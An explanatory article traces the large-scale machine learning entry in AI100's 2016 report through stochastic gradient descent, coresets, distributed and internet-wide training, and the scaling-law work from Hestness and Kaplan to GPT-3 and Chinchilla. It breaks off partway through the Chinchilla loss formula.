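# Scaling machine learning to very large datasets: the research direction named in AI100's 2016 report and what became of it

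## What the 2016 report said about very large datasets

Large-scale machine learning is artificial intelligence research on training computer programs with datasets too large for ordinary methods to process in a reasonable time. The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) is a Stanford University project that convenes a panel of experts about every five years. Its opening report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), listed large-scale machine learning first among eleven "hot" areas of research. A second report followed in 2021 and a third in November 2026. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) introduced the third report.

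The study began in December 2014 and grew out of a 2008–2009 panel on the long-term future of AI, which Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research had commissioned as president of the field's main scientific society. According to *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence* (Grosz and Stone, 2018), the organisers had expected to have several years to prepare, but they shortened the schedule because AI was entering daily life faster than they had foreseen. Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin chaired the first panel, whose seventeen members came from universities, companies, law, policy and economics. They were asked to anticipate how AI might change life in a typical North American city by 2030. The report's list of research areas was secondary to that task, and its entries are short.

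The list begins with large-scale machine learning and also includes deep learning, reinforcement learning, robotics, computer vision, natural language processing, collaborative systems, crowdsourcing and human computation, algorithmic game theory and computational social choice, the Internet of Things, and neuromorphic computing. In the fuller text of the list, AI100's *AI Research Trends (Annotated)*, the panel cautioned that these areas "currently receive greater attention than others", by one measure or another, and are "not necessarily more important or valuable". The order of the list is therefore not evidence that the panel thought large datasets mattered most. Some of the listed areas had been unpopular a few years earlier, and the panel expected other neglected areas to come back in the same way.

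The entry is three sentences long. The first says that researchers understand many of the basic problems of machine learning well, such as supervised and unsupervised learning. The second says that a major part of current work is scaling existing algorithms to "extremely large data sets". To illustrate what scaling requires, the third says that older methods could make several passes over the data, modern ones make a single pass, and some cases allow only sublinear methods, which look at a fraction of the data. The one-line version in the report's overview is a little broader because it also includes designing new learning algorithms.

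The entry on large-scale learning treats large datasets as a problem for algorithms to handle, and does not present larger models or more computing as sources of progress. Deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, has a separate entry about vision, speech and language. The panel knew that scale had helped. Under computer vision, it credited the field's dramatic gains to the combination of large-scale computing, large datasets and better neural network algorithms, and the overview of the main report says much the same about neural networks in general. But the panel did not include this point in the entry on large-scale learning. Scaling laws, the formulas that relate a model's performance to its size, data and computing, came later.

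The 2021 panel annotated the 2016 report. *Annotations on the 2016 Report* (Littman, Ajunwa and Berger, 2021) includes a summary of the comparison that covers geopolitics, military uses, regulation and social harms, but not large-scale machine learning. The annotated list has no remark on the entry on this topic either.

### What training involves

A machine-learning model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters, that turns an input into a prediction. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning*, a survey from June 2016 (Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal), uses as its first example a program that decides whether a document is about politics. The input records which words from a fixed vocabulary appear in the document. For one standard collection of news stories, that vocabulary has 47,152 words. The model's parameters are a weight for each word and a threshold. The model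 adds up the weights of the words present, subtracts the threshold, and classifies the document as political if the result is positive.

Setting the parameters requires a measure of how wrong a prediction is, called the loss. If the model's output is h and the right answer y is +1 or −1, a common choice is log(1 + exp(−hy)), which is near zero when h is large and has the right sign, and grows steadily as h moves in the wrong direction. Training means searching for parameters that make the average loss over the examples low. This average is a substitute for the real aim, a low loss on new documents, and it can mislead, because a program that memorised its examples would score perfectly on them and be useless on anything else.

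In supervised learning, an algorithm learns from examples that come with the right answer. In unsupervised learning, it finds structure in data without answers. The standard example is k-means clustering, which chooses k centres to minimise the average squared distance from each data point to its nearest centre. Here too the algorithm minimises a sum with one term for each data point. Every evaluation of the sum means going through all the data, so it takes longer as the dataset grows. One complete run through the data is called a pass, or epoch.

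The panel's first claim, that the basic problems are well understood, is true for models like the document classifier. Their average loss is convex, or bowl-shaped, so an algorithm going downhill cannot get stuck in a false minimum. The claim was less secure for neural networks. The network that won the 2012 ImageNet image-recognition contest had about 60 million parameters and a loss surface that is far from convex. Bottou and colleagues call the success of such models "enigmatic" and find it remarkable that one can do anything useful with them at all. The panel's wording, "many of the basic problems", allows for this exception.

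### Learning in a single pass

The standard way to lower the average loss is gradient descent. The gradient of the loss on one example is a list of numbers, one per parameter, that gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Batch gradient descent computes this gradient for all n examples, averages the results, and moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction, so each step requires a full pass through the data.

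Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which goes back to work by Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro in 1951, takes a step after every single example. With w for the parameters, the rule is

w(t+1) = w(t) − η(t) · ∇loss(w(t); x(t), y(t))

where (x(t), y(t)) is an example picked at random, ∇loss is the gradient on that example alone, and η(t) is the step size, which usually shrinks as training goes on. Any one step may point the wrong way, but on average the steps point downhill. In practice most people average over a small batch of examples, which steadies the steps somewhat.

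With a million training examples, batch gradient descent computes 100 million per-example gradients over a hundred full passes but updates the parameters only a hundred times. SGD updates them after every example, so a single pass makes a million updates from a million gradients. This is ten thousand times as many updates with a hundredth of the computation, though each update is far less reliable.

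Large datasets are also repetitive, which favours SGD. Bottou and colleagues imagine a training set made of ten copies of a smaller one. The best parameters are the same for both sets, but each batch step now takes ten times as much computation, while SGD runs exactly as before. Real data contain few exact copies but many near-duplicates. On the news-story data, SGD showed its typical pattern of improving very fast at first and slowing drastically after one or two passes. Far from the solution, nearly all examples give steps in similar directions, so a single example is enough to make progress. Close to the solution, the directions differ and the steps begin to cancel out. This speed doesn't include the time the experimenters spent running SGD repeatedly with different step sizes to find one that worked so well.

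Why a sloppy optimiser should produce a better model is less obvious. Nearly a decade before the AI100 report, Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, had worked out an answer. They split a model's excess error, the amount by which it falls short of the best possible predictor, into three terms:

excess error = approximation error + estimation error + optimisation error

The approximation error arises because the chosen family of models may not contain the best predictor. The estimation error comes from having only n examples to learn from. The optimisation error remains because the algorithm stopped before reaching the lowest average loss on those examples. Training is limited by the number of examples and the computing time available. Bottou and Bousquet call a problem small-scale if the examples run out first and large-scale if time runs out first. "Large-scale"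 therefore doesn't mean a fixed amount of data, and the same million examples may pose a small-scale problem on a fast computer and a large-scale one on a slow computer.

When there is enough time, it makes sense to use every example and optimise as exactly as possible. When time is short, fitting old examples more exactly leaves less time for new ones. To bring the average training loss within ρ of its minimum, batch gradient descent needs time proportional to n·log(1/ρ). SGD needs time proportional to 1/ρ, which is very long when ρ is small but does not depend on n. The goal, however, is low error on new data. Of the four algorithms compared, the two stochastic ones reach that goal fastest, even though they are the slowest to minimise the training loss. To halve the part of the excess error that more data and computing can remove, SGD needs about twice the time. Batch gradient descent needs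 somewhat more than twice the time if estimation error falls quickly as examples are added, and more than four times if it falls slowly.

These results concern limits and upper bounds for convex losses and models that are linear in their parameters, so they are only a guide for neural networks. Bottou and colleagues calculate that, under the most favourable statistical assumptions, the best error within a time budget T is proportional to 1/T for SGD and to roughly log(T)/T for the batch method, a modest gap. The constants can instead favour the batch method, because a loss surface that is much steeper in some directions than in others slows SGD more than batch gradient descent. SGD is also hard to spread over many machines because it reads and changes the shared parameters at every step, a difficulty that distributed training had to overcome.

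Experiments support the main point. In *Large Scale Machine Learning with Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Bottou trained a linear classifier on 781,265 news stories. An established program, SVMLight, took 23,642 seconds and misclassified 6.02% of the test stories. SGD reached the same error rate in 1.4 seconds, almost 17,000 times faster. That comparison overstates SGD's advantage, since a newer batch-style program, SVMPerf, reached 6.03% in 66 seconds, but SGD was still about 47 times faster than SVMPerf.

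The guarantee behind single-pass learning comes from a separate theorem about a refined version of SGD, which multiplies each step by a matrix describing the curvature of the loss. When one example is added to a dataset of n examples, the best parameters shift slightly. To a first approximation, that shift equals the step this second-order SGD would take on the new example. One pass therefore tracks the optimum as it shifts, and as the data grow, it generalises as well as a method that minimises the loss on the whole dataset exactly. Bottou acknowledges the weaknesses of this result. The matrix has one entry for every pair of parameters, which for a 47,152-word vocabulary means 2.2 billion entries. An alternative that takes less computation is to run plain SGD with slowly decreasing steps and average the parameters along the way. This has the same guarantee in the limit, and on one benchmark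 it came close to the optimum after a single pass. But nobody can say in advance how much data it needs to get near the limit, and the single pass may end first.

### Reading only part of the data

When even one pass costs too much, the simplest remedy is to throw data away at random. Bottou treats this as the baseline that any cleverer method has to beat, and for many purposes it is a strong one. Suppose one wants the average of some quantity over the dataset, such as the model's loss, and takes the average over m randomly chosen examples instead. If σ is the standard deviation of the quantity, the typical error is

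σ / √m

With m = 10,000 the square root is 100, so the error is 1% of the standard deviation. The size of the dataset has practically no effect on this error, so 10,000 examples work as well for a billion records (0.001% of the data) as for a million (1%). Making the error ten times smaller requires a sample a hundred times larger, here a million examples. The guarantee is also only probabilistic, since an unlucky sample can always mislead.

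A more serious weakness is that an error may be small next to the standard deviation and still be much larger than the answer. *Practical Coreset Constructions for Machine Learning* (Bachem, Lucic and Krause, 2017) gives the example of a clustering problem in which all n points lie at 0 except one, which lies at 1. With a single cluster centre at 0, the average squared distance to the centre is 1/n. For a million points, that average is 0.000001 and the standard deviation of the squared distances is about 0.001, so an estimate from a random sample of 10,000 points has a typical error of 0.00001, ten times the true value. About 99 in 100 such samples miss the point at 1 and give an estimate of zero.

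Coresets deal with this problem. A coreset, in the definition of *Coresets and Sketches* (2016), is a reduced dataset that serves as a proxy for the full one: the same algorithm runs on it and gives approximately the same result. Usually its points carry weights, so that one point can stand for many. Write F(Q) for the cost of a solution Q (a set of cluster centres, say) on the full data and G(Q) for its cost on the weighted subset. The subset is a strong coreset with tolerance ε if, for every possible solution Q,

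|F(Q) − G(Q)| ≤ ε · F(Q)

A weak coreset has to satisfy this inequality only for the best solution. A strong coreset limits how much worse the solution can be when it is found on the coreset instead of the full data. Let A be the best solution on the full data and B the best on the coreset. The inequality gives F(B) ≤ G(B)/(1 − ε) and G(A) ≤ (1 + ε)·F(A). Since B is the best on the coreset, G(B) ≤ G(A). Therefore F(B) ≤ F(A)·(1 + ε)/(1 − ε), which is at most (1 + 3ε)·F(A) for ε below one third. With a tolerance of 1%, F(B) is at most 3% higher than F(A). Plain random sampling doesn't guarantee this bound.

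The algorithm builds a coreset by sampling points unevenly. A point's sensitivity is the largest share of the total cost it could account for under any solution. The algorithm draws points in proportion to their sensitivity, or to an upper bound on it, and gives points that were more likely to be drawn less weight, so that the estimated cost is right on average. In the example above, the lone point can account for the entire cost, and the other 999,999 points together can account for no more than that. Exact sensitivity sampling would therefore pick the lone point in half of all draws. By Bachem and colleagues' bound, about 740 draws are then enough to estimate the cost of a single given solution to within 10%, with 95% confidence, and the number would be the same for a billion points. Covering all solutions at once takes more draws. For k-means in general, the sum of the sensitivities grows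 with the number of clusters but not with the number of data points, so the coreset can stay small as the dataset grows.

This method first has to identify the sensitive points. For k-means, Bachem and colleagues compute a rough clustering and then derive bounds from it, and both steps read all the data. Taken literally, the AI100 wording therefore covers uniform sampling, which reads only a fraction of the data, but not this construction. The summary it produces is sublinear in size, and so is the work done afterwards, which may involve many passes of a slow algorithm. The bounds also depend on the problem, so each new kind of model needs a new analysis. *Introduction to Core-sets* (2020) notes that even the definition of "coreset" varies from paper to paper.

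Coresets can be merged, which is especially useful for very large datasets. Combining the coresets of two separate datasets gives a coreset of all the data, and an algorithm can then compress the result again, though each compression adds a little error. A computer can therefore summarise a stream block by block without holding all of it in memory, and a group of machines can each summarise their own share of the data and pass on only the summaries.

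## How training was spread over thousands of chips

### From data clusters to DistBelief

When the AI100 panel wrote its report in 2016, internet companies were already processing their largest datasets on clusters of cheap machines. *A Berkeley View of Systems Challenges for AI* (Stoica, Song and colleagues, 2017) traces this practice to Google's MapReduce and its open-source counterpart, Apache Hadoop. In a MapReduce job, each machine applies the same operation to its own share of the data, and a second round combines the results. This works well for counting words or building mergeable coresets, but poorly for SGD, which needs the result of each step before it can begin the next.

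Dean, Corrado and colleagues (2012), in *Large Scale Distributed Deep Networks*, rejected MapReduce for this reason and described DistBelief, Google's software for training neural networks on thousands of machines. One of their models, a speech recogniser with 42 million parameters, fitted easily on a single machine, but its 1.1 billion training examples were too many to process one after another. Another, an image network, had 1.7 billion parameters, which alone take up 6.8 gigabytes at four bytes each. The graphics processors (GPUs) of the time typically had less than 6 gigabytes of memory.

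DistBelief split the image network across machines, which exchanged only the values that passed between their parts of the model. On 81 machines the network trained more than 12 times faster than on one. The speech model gained much less, because every unit in one of its layers connects to every unit in the next. On 8 machines it trained 2.2 times as fast as on one, and adding more machines slowed it down.

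To get through the data faster, DistBelief ran many copies of the model, each on its own share of the examples. A parameter server, spread over many machines, held the shared parameters. Each copy fetched the current parameters, computed a gradient on a small batch and sent it to the server, which applied it immediately. Because this training was asynchronous, no copy waited for another, and a crash stopped only one copy. Dean and colleagues trained the speech model to the same accuracy as a GPU-trained version in less than a tenth of the time.

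### Stale gradients and the return to synchronous updates

While one copy computes its gradient, the others keep changing the parameters, so the gradient is out of date by the time it reaches the server. *Revisiting Distributed Synchronous SGD* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2016) measured this staleness as the number of updates between reading the parameters and applying the gradient. With 40 machines training an 18-layer image network, the average was 14.5 updates for the top layer and 39 for the bottom one. The bottom layer's gradients are the stalest because the computation goes up through the network and back down, so each machine reads that layer's parameters first and sends its gradients last.

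Chen and colleagues also simulated staleness on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Its error rate was 0.36% with fresh gradients, 0.47% with an average staleness of 20 updates and 0.79% with 50. Beyond about 15 updates, training became unstable and sometimes collapsed.

In synchronous training, the server waits for a gradient from every machine, averages the gradients and makes one update. This is ordinary SGD with a larger batch, but each update has to wait for the slowest machine. In a trial with 100 machines, the 98th gradient arrived within two seconds in 80% of steps and the last one in only 30%, and the longest wait was 310 seconds. Chen and colleagues therefore added a few spare machines and discarded the gradients that arrived last. With 212 machines, this method finished 18 hours sooner than asynchronous training and produced a model about half a percentage point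 more accurate. With 53 machines, it took three hours longer than asynchronous training.

A central server still had to receive the gradients from every machine. *How to scale distributed deep learning?* (2016) points out that the server's incoming bandwidth limits the whole system. The standard remedy is to have the machines combine their gradients among themselves, an operation called all-reduce.

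### Data parallelism and the one-hour ImageNet run

Synchronous data parallelism with all-reduce repeats the following steps:

1. Every chip starts with an identical copy of the model.
2. The software splits the batch evenly among the chips.
3. Each chip computes the gradient on its own examples.
4. The chips average their gradients by all-reduce.
5. Every chip makes the same update, so the copies stay identical.

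In the ring version of all-reduce, each of n chips sends 2(n − 1)/n times the size of the gradient, according to *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026). That is 1.75 times for 8 chips and just under 2 times for a thousand, so the traffic per chip hardly grows. But the number of successive messages does grow, which increases the delay.

In *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD* (2017), Goyal, Dollár and colleagues used this method to train ResNet-50, an image network with about 25 million parameters, on ImageNet's 1.28 million images. Training took 29 hours on a server with 8 GPUs and batches of 256 images, and one hour on 256 GPUs with batches of 8,192. Each GPU processed 32 images per batch in both runs. Both runs also made 90 passes over the data, but the large-batch run made about 14,000 updates instead of 450,000, so each update had to move the parameters much further.

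Goyal and colleagues scaled the learning rate (the step size η) in proportion to the batch size, here from 0.1 to 3.2. If the gradient hardly changes over 32 small steps, one step 32 times as long on the combined batch ends in nearly the same place. This reasoning fails early in training, when the gradient changes quickly, so they raised the learning rate gradually over the first five passes through the data. The large-batch model misclassified 23.74% of the test images, against 23.60% for the small-batch one, a gap about as large as the random variation between runs. Without this warm-up, the error was 24.84%. Above 8,192 images per batch, the error rose even with the warm-up.

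### Why larger batches stop helping

In a small batch, the estimate of the true gradient (the one over all the data) is mostly noise, and doubling the batch makes each step almost twice as useful. In a very large batch the estimate is already nearly exact, and doubling the batch mostly wastes computation. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, derived a formula for the reduction in loss from one step with the best step size:

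ΔL(B) = ΔL_max / (1 + B_noise/B)

Here B is the batch size, ΔL_max is the reduction the exact gradient would give, and B_noise is the gradient noise scale. In its simplest form, the noise scale is the variance of the gradients across examples, summed over all parameters, divided by the squared length of the true gradient. A batch equal to the noise scale gives half the maximum progress per step. A batch ten times that size gives 91% of the maximum, or 1.8 times the progress for ten times the computation.

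For a whole training run, let S be the number of steps and E the number of examples needed to reach a given loss, and S_min and E_min the smallest possible values of each. Then

(S/S_min − 1) · (E/E_min − 1) = 1

The critical batch size is the minimum number of examples a run needs (E_min) divided by the minimum number of steps (S_min). A run at that batch size needs twice the minimum of each. The theory predicts that the critical batch size roughly equals the noise scale, and across eight tasks the noise scale predicted the largest useful batch to within an order of magnitude. Useful batches ranged from tens of thousands of images for ImageNet to millions of moments of play for a program that played the video game Dota 2.

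The derivation assumes plain SGD and a loss surface that curves equally in all directions. Developers of language models mostly use Adam, which adjusts the step size for each parameter separately. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) therefore measured the limit directly in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, using two language models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They resumed training from saved points in the original runs with several batch sizes and looked for the largest that did not raise the loss. The limit started near zero, grew quickly and levelled off at around 4,096 documents, or 17 million tokens (words or pieces of words). The noise scale underestimated it by several orders of magnitude. When they retrained the smaller model, enlarging the batch as the limit grew, it reached a slightly lower loss in 43% fewer steps.

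The useful batch size also depends on how long training lasts. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses a formula that Zhang and colleagues fitted to experiments, which puts the critical batch at 22.91 · D^0.47 tokens for a run on D tokens. That gives about 0.4 million tokens for a billion-token run and 3.4 million for one a hundred times longer. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) also finds that the useful batch grows with the amount of data and hardly at all with the size of the model. The optimiser matters too. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026), a 72-billion-parameter model reached a lower loss with Muon, a newer optimiser, than with a version of Adam, and did so at twice the batch size. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) argues that the 2018 trade-off between steps and data no longer holds in current training. The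 noise scale still explains well why the useful batch size has a limit, but developers have to find that limit by experiment.

### Dividing the model

Data parallelism requires every chip to hold the whole model, and training takes far more memory than the parameters alone. Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, count 16 bytes per parameter when training with Adam. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the count is as follows:

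| What the chips store | Bytes per parameter | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, 16-bit | 2 | 140 GB |
| Gradients, 16-bit | 2 | 140 GB |
| More precise 32-bit copy of the parameters | 4 | 280 GB |
| Adam's two running averages | 8 | 560 GB |
| Total | 16 | 1,120 GB |

This is 1.12 terabytes, which would fill 14 chips of 80 gigabytes each. The chips also need room for activations, the intermediate results that the gradient computation uses later. For a model of only 1.5 billion parameters, Rajbhandari and colleagues report that these take about 60 gigabytes with a batch of 32 sequences. Discarding most of them and recomputing them when needed cuts that to 8 gigabytes but adds about a third more computation.

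Tensor parallelism divides the work inside each layer. Every chip holds a slice of the layer's parameters and computes part of its output, and the chips combine these parts before the next layer starts. Because the chips must exchange data at every layer, the method works well only over the very fast links inside a server. When Rajbhandari and colleagues split a 40-billion-parameter model across two servers this way, the chips ran at less than 5% of their peak speed.

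Pipeline parallelism gives each chip a block of consecutive layers, so chips only need to send each other the values that pass between blocks. With four blocks and one batch at a time, three of the four chips are always idle. Splitting the batch into 16 smaller pieces keeps each chip busy for 16 of every 19 time slots, or 84% of the time. A longer pipeline needs more pieces and usually a larger batch, so the limit on useful batch size applies here too.

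ZeRO keeps data parallelism but removes the duplicated storage. On 64 chips, plain data parallelism would store the 1,120 gigabytes 64 times. If each chip keeps only its own 64th of the optimiser state (the 32-bit copy and Adam's averages), it needs 293 gigabytes. Dividing the gradients too reduces this to 155 gigabytes, and dividing the parameters as well reduces it to 17.5, which fits in its memory. The first two divisions add no traffic between chips, but the third raises total traffic by half, because each chip has to fetch the rest of a layer's parameters from the others just before using them.

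### Two documented runs

In 2024 Meta combined data, tensor and pipeline parallelism to train the 405-billion-parameter version of its Llama 3 language model on up to 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips. Its report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, lists 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours, mostly from hardware faults. That averages about one interruption per chip every six years. But in a synchronous run one failure stops all the chips, so doubling the number of chips halves the time between stoppages. Meta still kept the run training more than 90% of the time.

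A more recent example is Marin, a project with roots at Stanford that publishes its code, data and training curves during training. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes a model with 535 billion parameters, to be trained on 18 trillion tokens, with a planned finish on 1 December. It is a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only 23 billion of the parameters. This saves computation but not memory, since the chips must store all 535 billion. Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026) reports that the run uses 11 Nvidia GB200 NVL72 systems, with 792 GPUs in total, and about 2.7 × 10^24 operations, roughly a fourteenth of Llama 3's total. The team had to write its own software to place different experts on different chips. It first trained four smaller models, at about 1% of the final computation, and found an instability,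 which it corrected before the main run.

### Training across distant sites

All these methods rely on fast connections. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a 671-billion-parameter model with ordinary data parallelism over home internet links, with uploads of 60 megabits per second, would take 5,000 years, because each of the 235,000 updates would take eight days to transmit.

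DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, makes the exchanges rarer. Each site trains its own copy of the model for H steps without contacting the others. The sites then compute how far each copy has moved, average these changes over all M sites, and use the average as if it were a gradient:

Δ = (1/M) · Σ (old parameters − new parameters at site m)

An outer optimiser with momentum, which carries over part of the previous update, applies Δ to the shared model, and every site continues from the result. With H = 500, the sites communicate 500 times less often with only a small loss of quality, though the loss grows with the number of sites. According to Epoch AI, going from one site to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the training compute, and by simple extrapolation, 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute for the same result. A later version,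 Streaming DiLoCo, sends the parameters in portions while training continues, so the links never have to carry the whole model at once.

Sites still had to wait for one another until Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) brought back asynchronous updates. As in DistBelief, a central server merges the work, but it merges the results of many training steps instead of single gradients. It waits only for a minimum number of groups of chips and gives more weight to those that have processed more data. In a simulation of 2.4 million chips that each fail once a year, a single synchronous group spent 40% of its time on useful work, and 16 decoupled groups spent 86%. The assumed failure rate is about six times the rate during Llama 3's training, so the gain on more reliable hardware would be smaller. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a real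 test with a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronisation.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes what its developers say is the largest training run over the public internet, in both compute and model size. They trained a 72-billion-parameter model on 1.1 trillion tokens with participants who could join and leave freely. There were about 20 participants, each with eight Nvidia B200 GPUs, according to the newsletter Import AI's *ImportAI 449* (2026). They exchanged updates every 30 steps and sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 values. Each value sent took 2 bits, plus 12 for its position, so each group of 4,096 took 896 bits instead of 131,072, a 146-fold compression. Each machine added what it had left out to its next update,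 so those changes were delayed, not lost.

Other models are larger, at least by parameter count. A 2025 issue of Import AI covers DiLoCoX, a system that trained a 107-billion-parameter model over links of one gigabit per second, and Macrocosmos' *Orion-100B* announces another model of about 100 billion parameters. Macrocosmos also objects that few people can join a run that requires eight B200 GPUs, which cost about $50 an hour. *Agora* (2026), from Pluralis Research, addresses this problem by splitting the model across participants. Its 330 machines, most of them with consumer GPUs, trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model in 40 days at 63% of the efficiency of a data centre.

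Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, against 65.6% for LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in a data centre on nearly twice as many tokens. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, Covenant-72B scored 80.6% against LLaMA-2's 84.3%. The two models learned from different data, so the scores do not isolate the effect of training over the internet. LLaMA-2 also dates from 2023 and is well behind the best models of 2026.

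The gap in computation is much wider. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10^23 operations, which is within the range of earlier internet runs. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI compared those earlier runs with the largest centralised models and found a gap of about a thousandfold. The computation used by internet runs had been growing 20-fold a year and that used by frontier runs 5-fold, and at those rates they would meet in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that the growth will last that long, mainly because of the supply of chips rather than bandwidth. The network that trained Covenant-72B had about one three-hundredth of the computing speed of a frontier data centre.

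## How more data and larger models became a predictable route to progress, 2017 to 2022

### What more data was worth in 2017

In 2016, the main question about very large datasets was how an algorithm could process them. In 2017, two industrial research groups published measurements of how much models improve with more data.

For five years, computer-vision researchers had built larger networks for faster chips but still trained them on the same million or so ImageNet images. In *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017) instead used a Google collection of 300 million images. An algorithm had labelled these from web pages and user feedback, and about 20% of the labels were wrong. The team trained a 101-layer network on random subsets of 10, 30 and 100 million images and on the full collection, then trained each version further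 to find objects in photographs. Accuracy grew with the logarithm of the number of images, so each tripling of the data raised it by roughly the same amount.

On COCO, a standard test of this task, the network scored 34.3 out of 100 after training on ImageNet and 36.7 after training on the 300 million images. Larger networks gained more from the extra data. A 152-layer network gained about 3 points, while a 50-layer network gained 1.9. Four passes over the images took two months on 50 GPUs, and the score was still rising when the team stopped training.

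Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, covered four fields at Baidu, using about 50 years of GPU time. They cut each dataset into random subsets, each about twice as large as the one before, and searched for the model size that worked best on each. In every field the error followed a power law,

error = k · m^(−b)

where m is the number of training examples, k depends on the problem and the model, and b sets how fast the error falls. The last two columns below follow from the measured exponents.

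| Task | Exponent b | Fall in error when data doubles | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 0.309 | 19% | 9 times |
| Speech recognition | 0.299 | 19% | 10 times |
| Translation | 0.128 | 8% | 225 times |
| Predicting the next character | 0.094 | 6% | 1,600 times |
| Predicting the next word | 0.066 | 4% | 39,000 times |

Statistical theory had mostly predicted exponents of 0.5, where halving the error takes four times the data, or 1, where it takes twice the data. The real exponents were much smaller, and nobody could derive them in advance. Better network designs reduced the error at every dataset size but left the exponent unchanged. A developer could therefore compare designs on a small dataset and project the results to a large one.

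The projection does not hold for very small datasets. With fewer than about 25 images per category, the image networks did no better than guessing. It also fails when a model of fixed size has more data than it can use. A speech model with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at about 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million at about 860 hours. Hestness and colleagues also expected every curve to flatten eventually at an error that no model can remove, but their experiments did not reach that point. They found it curious that Sun and colleagues had reported a logarithm instead of a power law, but Sun and colleagues tested only four dataset sizes over a 30-fold range, which can hardly distinguish the two.

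### Why text and the transformer mattered

Text offered far more training data than labelled images, because it needs no labels. A language model learns to predict the next token, and the text itself supplies the right answer. AI100's second report, *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (2021), calls this self-supervised learning. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over the text. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14%. The other advance was the transformer, a network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. Earlier language models were mostly recurrent networks, which process a passage one token at a time. A transformer uses adjustable weights, called attention, to draw on the most relevant earlier tokens, and during training it predicts the next token at every position at once.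 A passage of 1,024 tokens provides about a thousand predictions in one parallel calculation, which suits GPUs and the methods for spreading training over many chips.

### Kaplan's power laws and GPT-3

At OpenAI, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text. They found three power laws, each of which holds when the other two quantities are not the bottleneck:

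- L = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076 for the number of parameters N
- L = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095 for the number of tokens D
- L = (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050 for training compute C, in units of 8.64 × 10^19 operations

Doubling the parameters lowered the loss by about 5%, doubling the data by 6% and doubling the compute by 3%. The network's shape hardly affected the loss, even when the ratio of width to depth varied 40-fold.

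Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and computing the gradient takes about four more. Training compute is therefore usually estimated as C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. With a fixed amount of compute, a larger model has to be trained on fewer tokens. Kaplan and colleagues found that larger models learned more from each token, and concluded that developers should train very large models and stop well before the loss levels off. They estimated that the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the dataset as C^0.27, so with a hundred times more compute, the model should be about 29 times larger and the dataset only about 3.5 times larger.

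OpenAI tested this approach with GPT-3, a transformer with 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier model of its kind. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, trained it on 300 billion tokens drawn from a collection of about 500 billion. They sampled more often from the sources they considered higher quality, so training went through Wikipedia about three times but used less than half of the filtered web pages, the largest source.

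Earlier language models usually needed fine-tuning, which is further training on thousands of examples of each new task. Brown and colleagues instead gave GPT-3 a description of the task and typically 10 to 100 solved examples in its input, without changing any parameters. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, GPT-3 answered 64.3% of questions correctly with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. These results matched or beat those of fine-tuned models that also answered without looking anything up. GPT-3 did poorly on some other tests, including several that measured reading comprehension or the ability to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Average accuracy on 42 tests rose fairly smoothly with model size across eight sizes, and it rose faster when the input contained examples. GPT-2, the 1.5-billion-parameter predecessor of GPT-3, had mostly lacked the ability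 to learn from examples in its input, according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021).

### Chinchilla

By early 2022 several companies had built models even larger than GPT-3, and most had trained them on roughly the same 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, tested whether this was a good use of the computation. The team, at DeepMind, trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and estimated the best division between size and data by three methods:

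1. Training curves. They trained each of a range of model sizes for four different lengths of time. At 1,500 levels of compute, they recorded which run had the lowest loss, and fitted power laws to the sizes and token counts of those runs.
2. Fixed budgets. For each of nine compute budgets, they trained models of many sizes, giving the smaller ones more tokens. Plotted against model size, the final loss forms a valley, because a very small model lacks capacity and a very large one sees too little data. A parabola fitted to each valley gives the best size.
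3. A formula for the loss, fitted to the final results of all these runs.

The formula is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

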